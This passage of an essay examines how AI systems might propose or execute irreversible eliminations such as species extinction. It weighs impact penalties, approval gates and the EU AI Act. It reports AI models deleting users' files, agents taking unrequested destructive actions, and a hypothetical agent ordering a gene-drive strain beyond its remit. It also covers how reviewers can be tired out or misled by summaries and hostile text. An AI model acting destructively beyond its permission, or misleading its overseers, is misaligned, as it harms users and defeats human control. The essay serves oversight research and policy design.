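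OpenAI has trained a narrow form of this caution into its coding models. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits. OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during training and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. This is much simpler than a general penalty because the designers chose in advance what to protect.

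For GPT-5.6, a later family of models, OpenAI stopped relying on extra-cautious instructions and put more of the caution into training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the largest model, Sol, a score of 0.83 for not overwriting users' data, slightly below the 0.88 scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Both scored 0.44 on a stricter measure that also required completing a difficult task correctly. The Decoder reported that, after its release, GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, but warns that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings.

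Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply attainable utility preservation to language models more directly. They replace the *Q* values with scores from several other models, which act as overseers. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a safe baseline action, and the penalty is the sum of the differences. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

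*U* − *λ* × penalty,

where *U* is the main model's own rating of the action. The designers need not guess *λ*. They choose a target rate of violations, *α*, and after each step the system adds *η*(*ℓ* − *α*) to *λ*, where *ℓ* is the harm it has just observed and *η* is the size of the adjustment. Harm above the target makes it more cautious, and harmless steps make it less so.

In a text adventure full of moral choices, the main model committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5 per cent without restraint. A method that aimed for a rate of 10 per cent reduced it to 10.9 per cent, while the average game score fell only from 54 to 49. Always taking the safest action eliminated violations but lowered the score to 35. The method also stayed close to its targets in a test with coding agents.

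These are good results for frequent, small harms, but the mechanism is poorly suited to irreversible eliminations. It adjusts after a failure, which is too late if a species has been lost. It also relaxes while things go well. With *η* at 0.1 and a target of 5 per cent, a violation with *ℓ* = 1 raises *λ* by 0.095 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless steps reverse the increase from one violation. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and that it needs a baseline action known to be safe.

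### Does it scale?

Relative reachability in its exact form does not scale, because it compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable for anything more complex than a grid. A freezer with 100 vials, each present or missing, already has about 10³⁰ states. Turner and colleagues expected attainable utility preservation to scale better, because it needs only one set of estimates for each auxiliary goal. But the overseers in the language-model version give opinions about an action without working out what would remain possible afterwards. If none of them realises that a vial is the last of its kind, they may score discarding it the same as leaving it alone, and the penalty is then zero for any value of *λ*.

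Any such penalty requires predicting an action's consequences, and *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) argues that language-model agents mostly lack a model that does this before they act. One alternative is for people to classify actions in advance. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which cites relative reachability as a precedent, proposes a registry that assigns each type of action to a reversibility class, so that software can classify a request without consulting a language model. This is practical for familiar tools, but people still have to judge what goes into the registry, and a single class may not fit every action of the same type. For example, discarding a vial may be routine for most vials but irreversible for one.

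Another approach is to train agents to undo their mistakes. *Learning to Undo* (2025) reports over 99 per cent fewer catastrophic failures and illegal actions in two simple test environments. But it found that the ability to roll back a bad step was critical, so an agent cannot learn this way to avoid extinctions, which cannot be rolled back.

Even if the penalty scaled, a large enough task reward would outweigh any side effect in both original formulas, so an agent convinced that an extinction would save a million lives would go ahead, even if it was wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes ranking objectives instead of adding them up. Deference to people comes first, and a version of attainable utility preservation also ranks above the task, so no expected benefit from the task could outweigh either. Teaching a system to measure those objectives accurately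 remains unsolved. A strict ranking also brings back the omelette problem, since an agent that always put low impact above its task might never break an egg. People would have to specify which irreversible effects a task permits, and permission to destroy a virus or a species would have to come from someone entitled to give it.

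## What should an AI-proposed elimination have to pass?

The smallpox and species cases suggest seven tests for an AI-proposed elimination. Each test is an inference from how people handled a case. Neither the World Health Assembly nor the *Science* paper set rules for AI.

| Test | Case behind it | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elimination necessary? | People can end malaria without ending the mosquito, but the screwworm does its harm itself | Refuse if a remedy that someone has committed to provide would end the harm |
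| What could still be learned? | Smallpox research answered questions without producing a decision | Wait only for a finding that would change the decision |
| Can a sample or record be kept, and at what risk? | Stored variola virus could start an outbreak; stored ibex cells could not | Keep what is safe to keep, and settle beforehand who holds it |
| Who has standing? | A gene drive released in one country could spread to its neighbours | Ask everyone the loss would reach, starting with those who have most at stake |
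| What is the default, and when does it lapse? | The 2002 smallpox resolution had no end date | Put an expiry date on permission to eliminate and on permission to keep |
| Can it proceed in stages? | The first open release of a spreading gene drive may be the last real choice | Find the last step that people can undo, and decide before taking the next |
| Can anyone verify completion? | Vector discarded 200 samples unobserved, and forgotten vials turned up in Maryland | Do not count on benefits that require total absence unless someone can check for it |

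A proposal that fails the necessity test, or that lacks the agreement of people with standing, should go no further. One that fails another test should usually be revised, since governments can add an expiry date or pay for a missing study. But the tests can conflict, so counting how many a proposal passes isn't enough to judge it. For example, keeping a sample means the elimination is never quite complete.

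### Advice to end the screwworm

Suppose several agriculture ministries in the Americas ask an AI system how to stop the screwworm outbreak, and it recommends making the species extinct in the wild. Governments are already under pressure to stop the outbreak. *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reported on 29 November that a shortage of sterile flies was hampering the American response.

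The result of the necessity test depends partly on why the sterile-fly barrier failed. Gibson (2026), in *Mosquitoes, Screwworms, and Revisiting the Problem of Control*, lists the suspected causes reported by the Financial Times. Livestock farming had expanded into former buffer zones, and more animals and migrants were crossing the region. The sterile males may also have become less attractive to females, because the programme was slow to replace ageing strains.

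An AI system could test these explanations against records of cattle movements, fly releases and new cases. If weak fly strains explain most of the failure, better flies might restore the barrier, but it might fail again if farms now fill the buffer zones. People first have to decide whether the goal includes protecting animals south of the barrier, because the analysis can't settle that.

The wording of the test matters as much as the data. In Arizona State University's *Gene editing, extinction and ethics* (2025), Gregory Kaebnick, the *Science* paper's lead author, states the test strictly: "There cannot be an alternative solution." A system that applied this literally would reject extinction, because sterile flies worked for decades. If its instructions counted only permanent solutions as alternatives, it would probably accept extinction. Officials should be aware of this choice of wording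 and make it themselves.

The system could also list what nobody yet knows about the fly's ecological role. Ecologists can study much of this in South America while the fly still lives there. *Policy advocacy for eradicating screwworm*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, puts Uruguay's losses at $40–150 million a year. A three-year delay might cost Uruguay up to $450 million, but only if the extinction effort could otherwise begin at once and end the losses immediately. Ecological research done while the genetic methods are still in development would not delay that effort.

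The system could compare the risk of flies escaping from a living colony with what scientists would lose by keeping only preserved specimens and a genetic record. Governments would still have to decide whether to keep the colony.

The ministries that asked for advice do not speak for everyone in the fly's range. Uruguay's agricultural research institute received $450,000 in 2024 to develop a gene drive for the screwworm, according to the same post, but neighbouring countries may not want one. An AI system could identify the affected communities and translate the proposal for them. If it also summarised their replies, officials might never see the strongest objections. That would weaken the communities' real influence, which Kaebnick defines as "the ability to shape a project, including to argue against it".

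Staging worked in the northern campaign against the screwworm, which the American Society for Microbiology's *New World Screwworm* credits to decades of cooperation between countries. But the same approach could lead to an extinction that nobody had approved. If each South American country lawfully eliminated its own flies, the last local elimination would end the species.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents, in which an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Governments should therefore decide on full extinction openly, before the first step they cannot undo. Until they do, they should keep releasing sterile flies by default. Any approval of extinction should lapse after a few years unless they renew it.

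Verifying that the screwworm had been eliminated would be difficult. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *Screwworm Fight Must Include Wildlife Surveillance* warns that infestations can go undetected in wildlife and remote areas, and that illegal cattle movements help spread the fly. The fly can also return after a long absence. *The Fall and Rise of Screwworm* (Potter, 2026) reports a 2016 outbreak in the Florida Keys, which officials contained.

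An AI system could help choose where to survey. If each survey had a 60 per cent chance of finding a surviving population, and the surveys' errors were independent, five surveys would all miss it only about 1 per cent of the time. But if all five teams avoided the same forest, five empty surveys would be little better evidence of absence than one.

In this example the recommendation does not yet pass. Extinction may be necessary if the goal is relief throughout the fly's range, but the ministries lack the ecological research and the agreement of the other countries. They could still follow part of the advice now by repairing the barrier, paying for the research and setting a date to consider extinction.

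Anyone judging an AI-proposed elimination should also consider the precedent it would set. In The Hastings Center's *Flesh-eating Worms Grab Attention. How Should Attention Affect Policy?*, Kaebnick worries that one well-justified extinction could lead to others with much weaker reasons. He recommends slowing the decision down, using formal methods of deliberation and judging each case individually. AI could increase this risk because many governments might consult the same system, and if it applied a precedent too broadly, the error would affect all of their decisions.

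### When the system can act

Now suppose the ministries let the system run the sterile-fly programme with the objective of reducing new cases. It orders flies, schedules flights and pays contractors. When a supplier offers a modified strain that would spread through the wild population, the system orders it, and the purchase looks like hundreds of earlier ones.

Now that the system can act without officials first adopting its advice, its mistakes will do harm unless somebody notices them in time. The tests therefore have to become limits on what the system can do. For example, the ordering software could reject any strain that isn't on a list the governments maintain, however good the system's reasons for ordering it. Having the system complete the seven tests itself would not be enough, because no analysis can give it the standing to make the decision.

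AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, takes a similar approach to classifying risk. It has fixed rules override a language model's risk rating, because hostile text in a request could cause the model to rate a dangerous action as low-risk.

Switching the system off could also do harm. If releases of sterile flies stopped during an outbreak, the wild population would recover. In a safe shutdown, people would take over the routine releases and nothing new would be allowed to start.

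### How approval fails

The ministries could require an official to approve every order. That protects the species only if the official might say no.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved 40 per cent of these seven. Twelve of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which the task did not call for. Nothing real was at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files.

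Rubber-stamping is usually attributed to fatigue. AWS warns that it happens when every action is sent to a reviewer. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. So a long record of approvals may not show that the agent has earned trust.

But asking less often may not be enough. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. The groups differed in several ways, so this doesn't prove that fewer prompts made people careless, but it suggests that an official who sees only one request a month could still approve a bad one.

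Prompts can also fail to show what an action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. An official who saw only a product code for the modified flies would also be deciding without seeing the effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

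*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found that time pressure did not make people fall for wrong advice more often, but it appeared to hurt their performance more when they did. The unchanged frequency is little reassurance for an elimination, because even one mistake could be irreversible.

If all the evidence comes from the AI system that made the proposal, including the choice of studies and the summary of objections, even a careful official with plenty of time can check only whether the argument is consistent. Checking a claim about screwworm ecology independently could take months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort.

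An attacker could tire reviewers out or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates both kinds of attack.

The problem may also get worse over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising automated systems wears down the skills that supervision requires. A ministry that let its entomologists go because its AI system seemed reliable might have nobody left who could tell when the system was wrong.

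### Gates, second signatures, delays and outside review

Governments could add several safeguards to an official's approval, and each addresses a different weakness.

| Safeguard | What it adds | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The system cannot proceed until a person agrees | The person agrees out of habit |
| Two-person approval | A second chance to notice a mistake | Both people rely on the same summary |
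| Delay period | Time for objections and new evidence | Nobody uses the time, while the original harm continues |
| Independent review | Evidence and judgement from outside the system | The reviewers use the same AI model or depend on the sponsor |

Two-person approval adds protection only to the extent that the two people judge independently. In Yan's study, about 35 per cent of those who saw every action approved the deletion. If two such people decided independently and both had to agree, the deletion would go through about 12 per cent of the time. If both trusted the same misleading summary, the second approval might add almost no protection. As one remedy, Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own view before they see the system's recommendation.

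Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. This would suit eliminations, because real proposals would be too rare to show whether reviewers were paying attention. They further propose that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it. That would disqualify a supplier of modified flies, and perhaps a minister who had promised voters a quick end to the outbreak. The paper did not test how well these measures work for irreversible decisions.

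A delay is useful only if someone has a task to complete before it ends. Ninety days in which outside ecologists check the system's sources and neighbouring governments reply would be more useful than a year in which no one reviews the proposal. AWS recommends that the system normally block an action if no reviewer answers in time. Blocking is the right default for releasing a spreading strain, but not for the routine releases that hold back the wild flies.

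For an elimination, independent review is the most important of the four safeguards, because it is the only one sure to bring in evidence the AI system did not supply. The review needs an approval gate to enforce it, since a system that can act without permission can ignore a review. Using all four safeguards would be far too slow for ordinary office work, but governments would rarely have to decide on an extinction.

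### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act contains a detailed duty of human oversight, but that duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness alone may not help much when checking a claim takes months.

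Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result separately only in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

The article has no separate procedure for irreversible actions. Before the Commission adds a use to Annex III, it must consider the criteria in *Article 7*, including how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. Irreversibility can therefore help bring a use under the oversight rules, but it does not change what the overseer has to do.

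That criterion is unlikely to cover the screwworm adviser. The Commission can add uses only in areas that Annex III already covers, such as employment and law enforcement, and pest control does not obviously fit any of them. The article also addresses harm to people, so the loss of a species would count only if it affected someone's health, safety or rights.

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, voluntary guidance from Partnership on AI, recommends stronger monitoring as an agent's actions become harder to undo. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments and deleting data.

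Laws on wildlife may matter more than laws on AI, because they can restrict an extinction whoever proposes it. But in *The Prospect of Using Genome Editing for Deliberate Extinction*, Kaebnick, Collins and Jayaram describe how deliberate extinction fits with the US Endangered Species Act as a still-emerging issue. The Act's exemption committee also shows how a procedure meant for exceptional cases can become more routine. Kaebnick writes in an essay on screwworm that the Trump administration has proposed using the committee more often. In spring 2026 the administration invoked it to waive limits on oil drilling thought to endanger the nearly extinct Rice's whale.

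### Deaths while reviewers deliberate

One objection to all these tests is that people may die while officials carry them out. Suppose a gene drive were ready that would prevent a tenth of the 610,000 annual malaria deaths, on top of those other measures would prevent. Each month of delay would mean about 5,000 more deaths. A reviewer who asked for three more months would need a reason strong enough to justify about 15,000 deaths.

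The harm from waiting begins only when the elimination is ready, however, and officials can complete most of the tests before then. While developers work on the genetic methods, governments can study the ecology, consult the people affected and agree on an expiry date. They can use bed nets and release sterile flies without waiting for any of these steps.

There may still be some delay at the end, for example if a late finding casts doubt on the plan. Reviewers should then state how many deaths they expect the delay to cause and when it will end. If they expect many deaths and the finding is unlikely to change the decision, they should let the elimination proceed.

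### A veto for everyone

Another objection is that giving every party a veto would stall decisions. The smallpox record supports this objection, because countries have failed to agree on a date for destroying the virus since 2002. A veto could also have blocked the eradication campaign, since most delegates opposed the first proposal in 1953.

People can have standing without having a veto. Everyone affected could have a right to object and receive an answer, while only the countries in a gene drive's likely path would vote. A large majority could be enough, with a deadline for replies. The vote should cover only the irreversible step, so that one reluctant government could not also stop research or local control elsewhere. It would also help to put an expiry date on any decision not to proceed.

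This does not fully answer the objection, because neither case shows how large a majority would justify overriding a country that refused.

### A system more reliable than its overseers

The hardest objection to answer is that the system may be right more often than the people checking it. Some evidence supports this. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, AI assistance generally improved people's performance. In a third group in Yan's study, a model decided which actions to refer to the user. It referred all seven unrequested actions, and users approved 46 per cent of them anyway.

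Mitchell and colleagues reply that some failures will always remain, partly because flexible systems serve people whose needs conflict. That is a good reason to keep some oversight, but it does not show that the overseers would do better.

A stronger reply is that nobody could measure a system's reliability at choosing extinctions. To be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below 1 per cent, a government would need to see about 300 eliminations in a row without a mistake. The government could instead test the system on reversible decisions, for example by comparing its forecasts with the results of local suppression. A good record on those decisions would justify shorter checks of the system's factual claims, though it might not carry over to the loss of a whole species.

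Accurate forecasts would not justify letting an AI system approve an extinction, because accuracy is no substitute for the agreement of the people who would live with the result. If the system really is more reliable than people are, they will sometimes refuse a proposal that would have saved lives, which is a real drawback of leaving the decision to them.

Governments could still benefit from the AI's reliability by letting it block an elimination but not approve one. In Yan's study, a model that could block whatever it referred would have stopped all seven unrequested actions. It would also have stopped three of the eleven required actions, but people could have reconsidered those.
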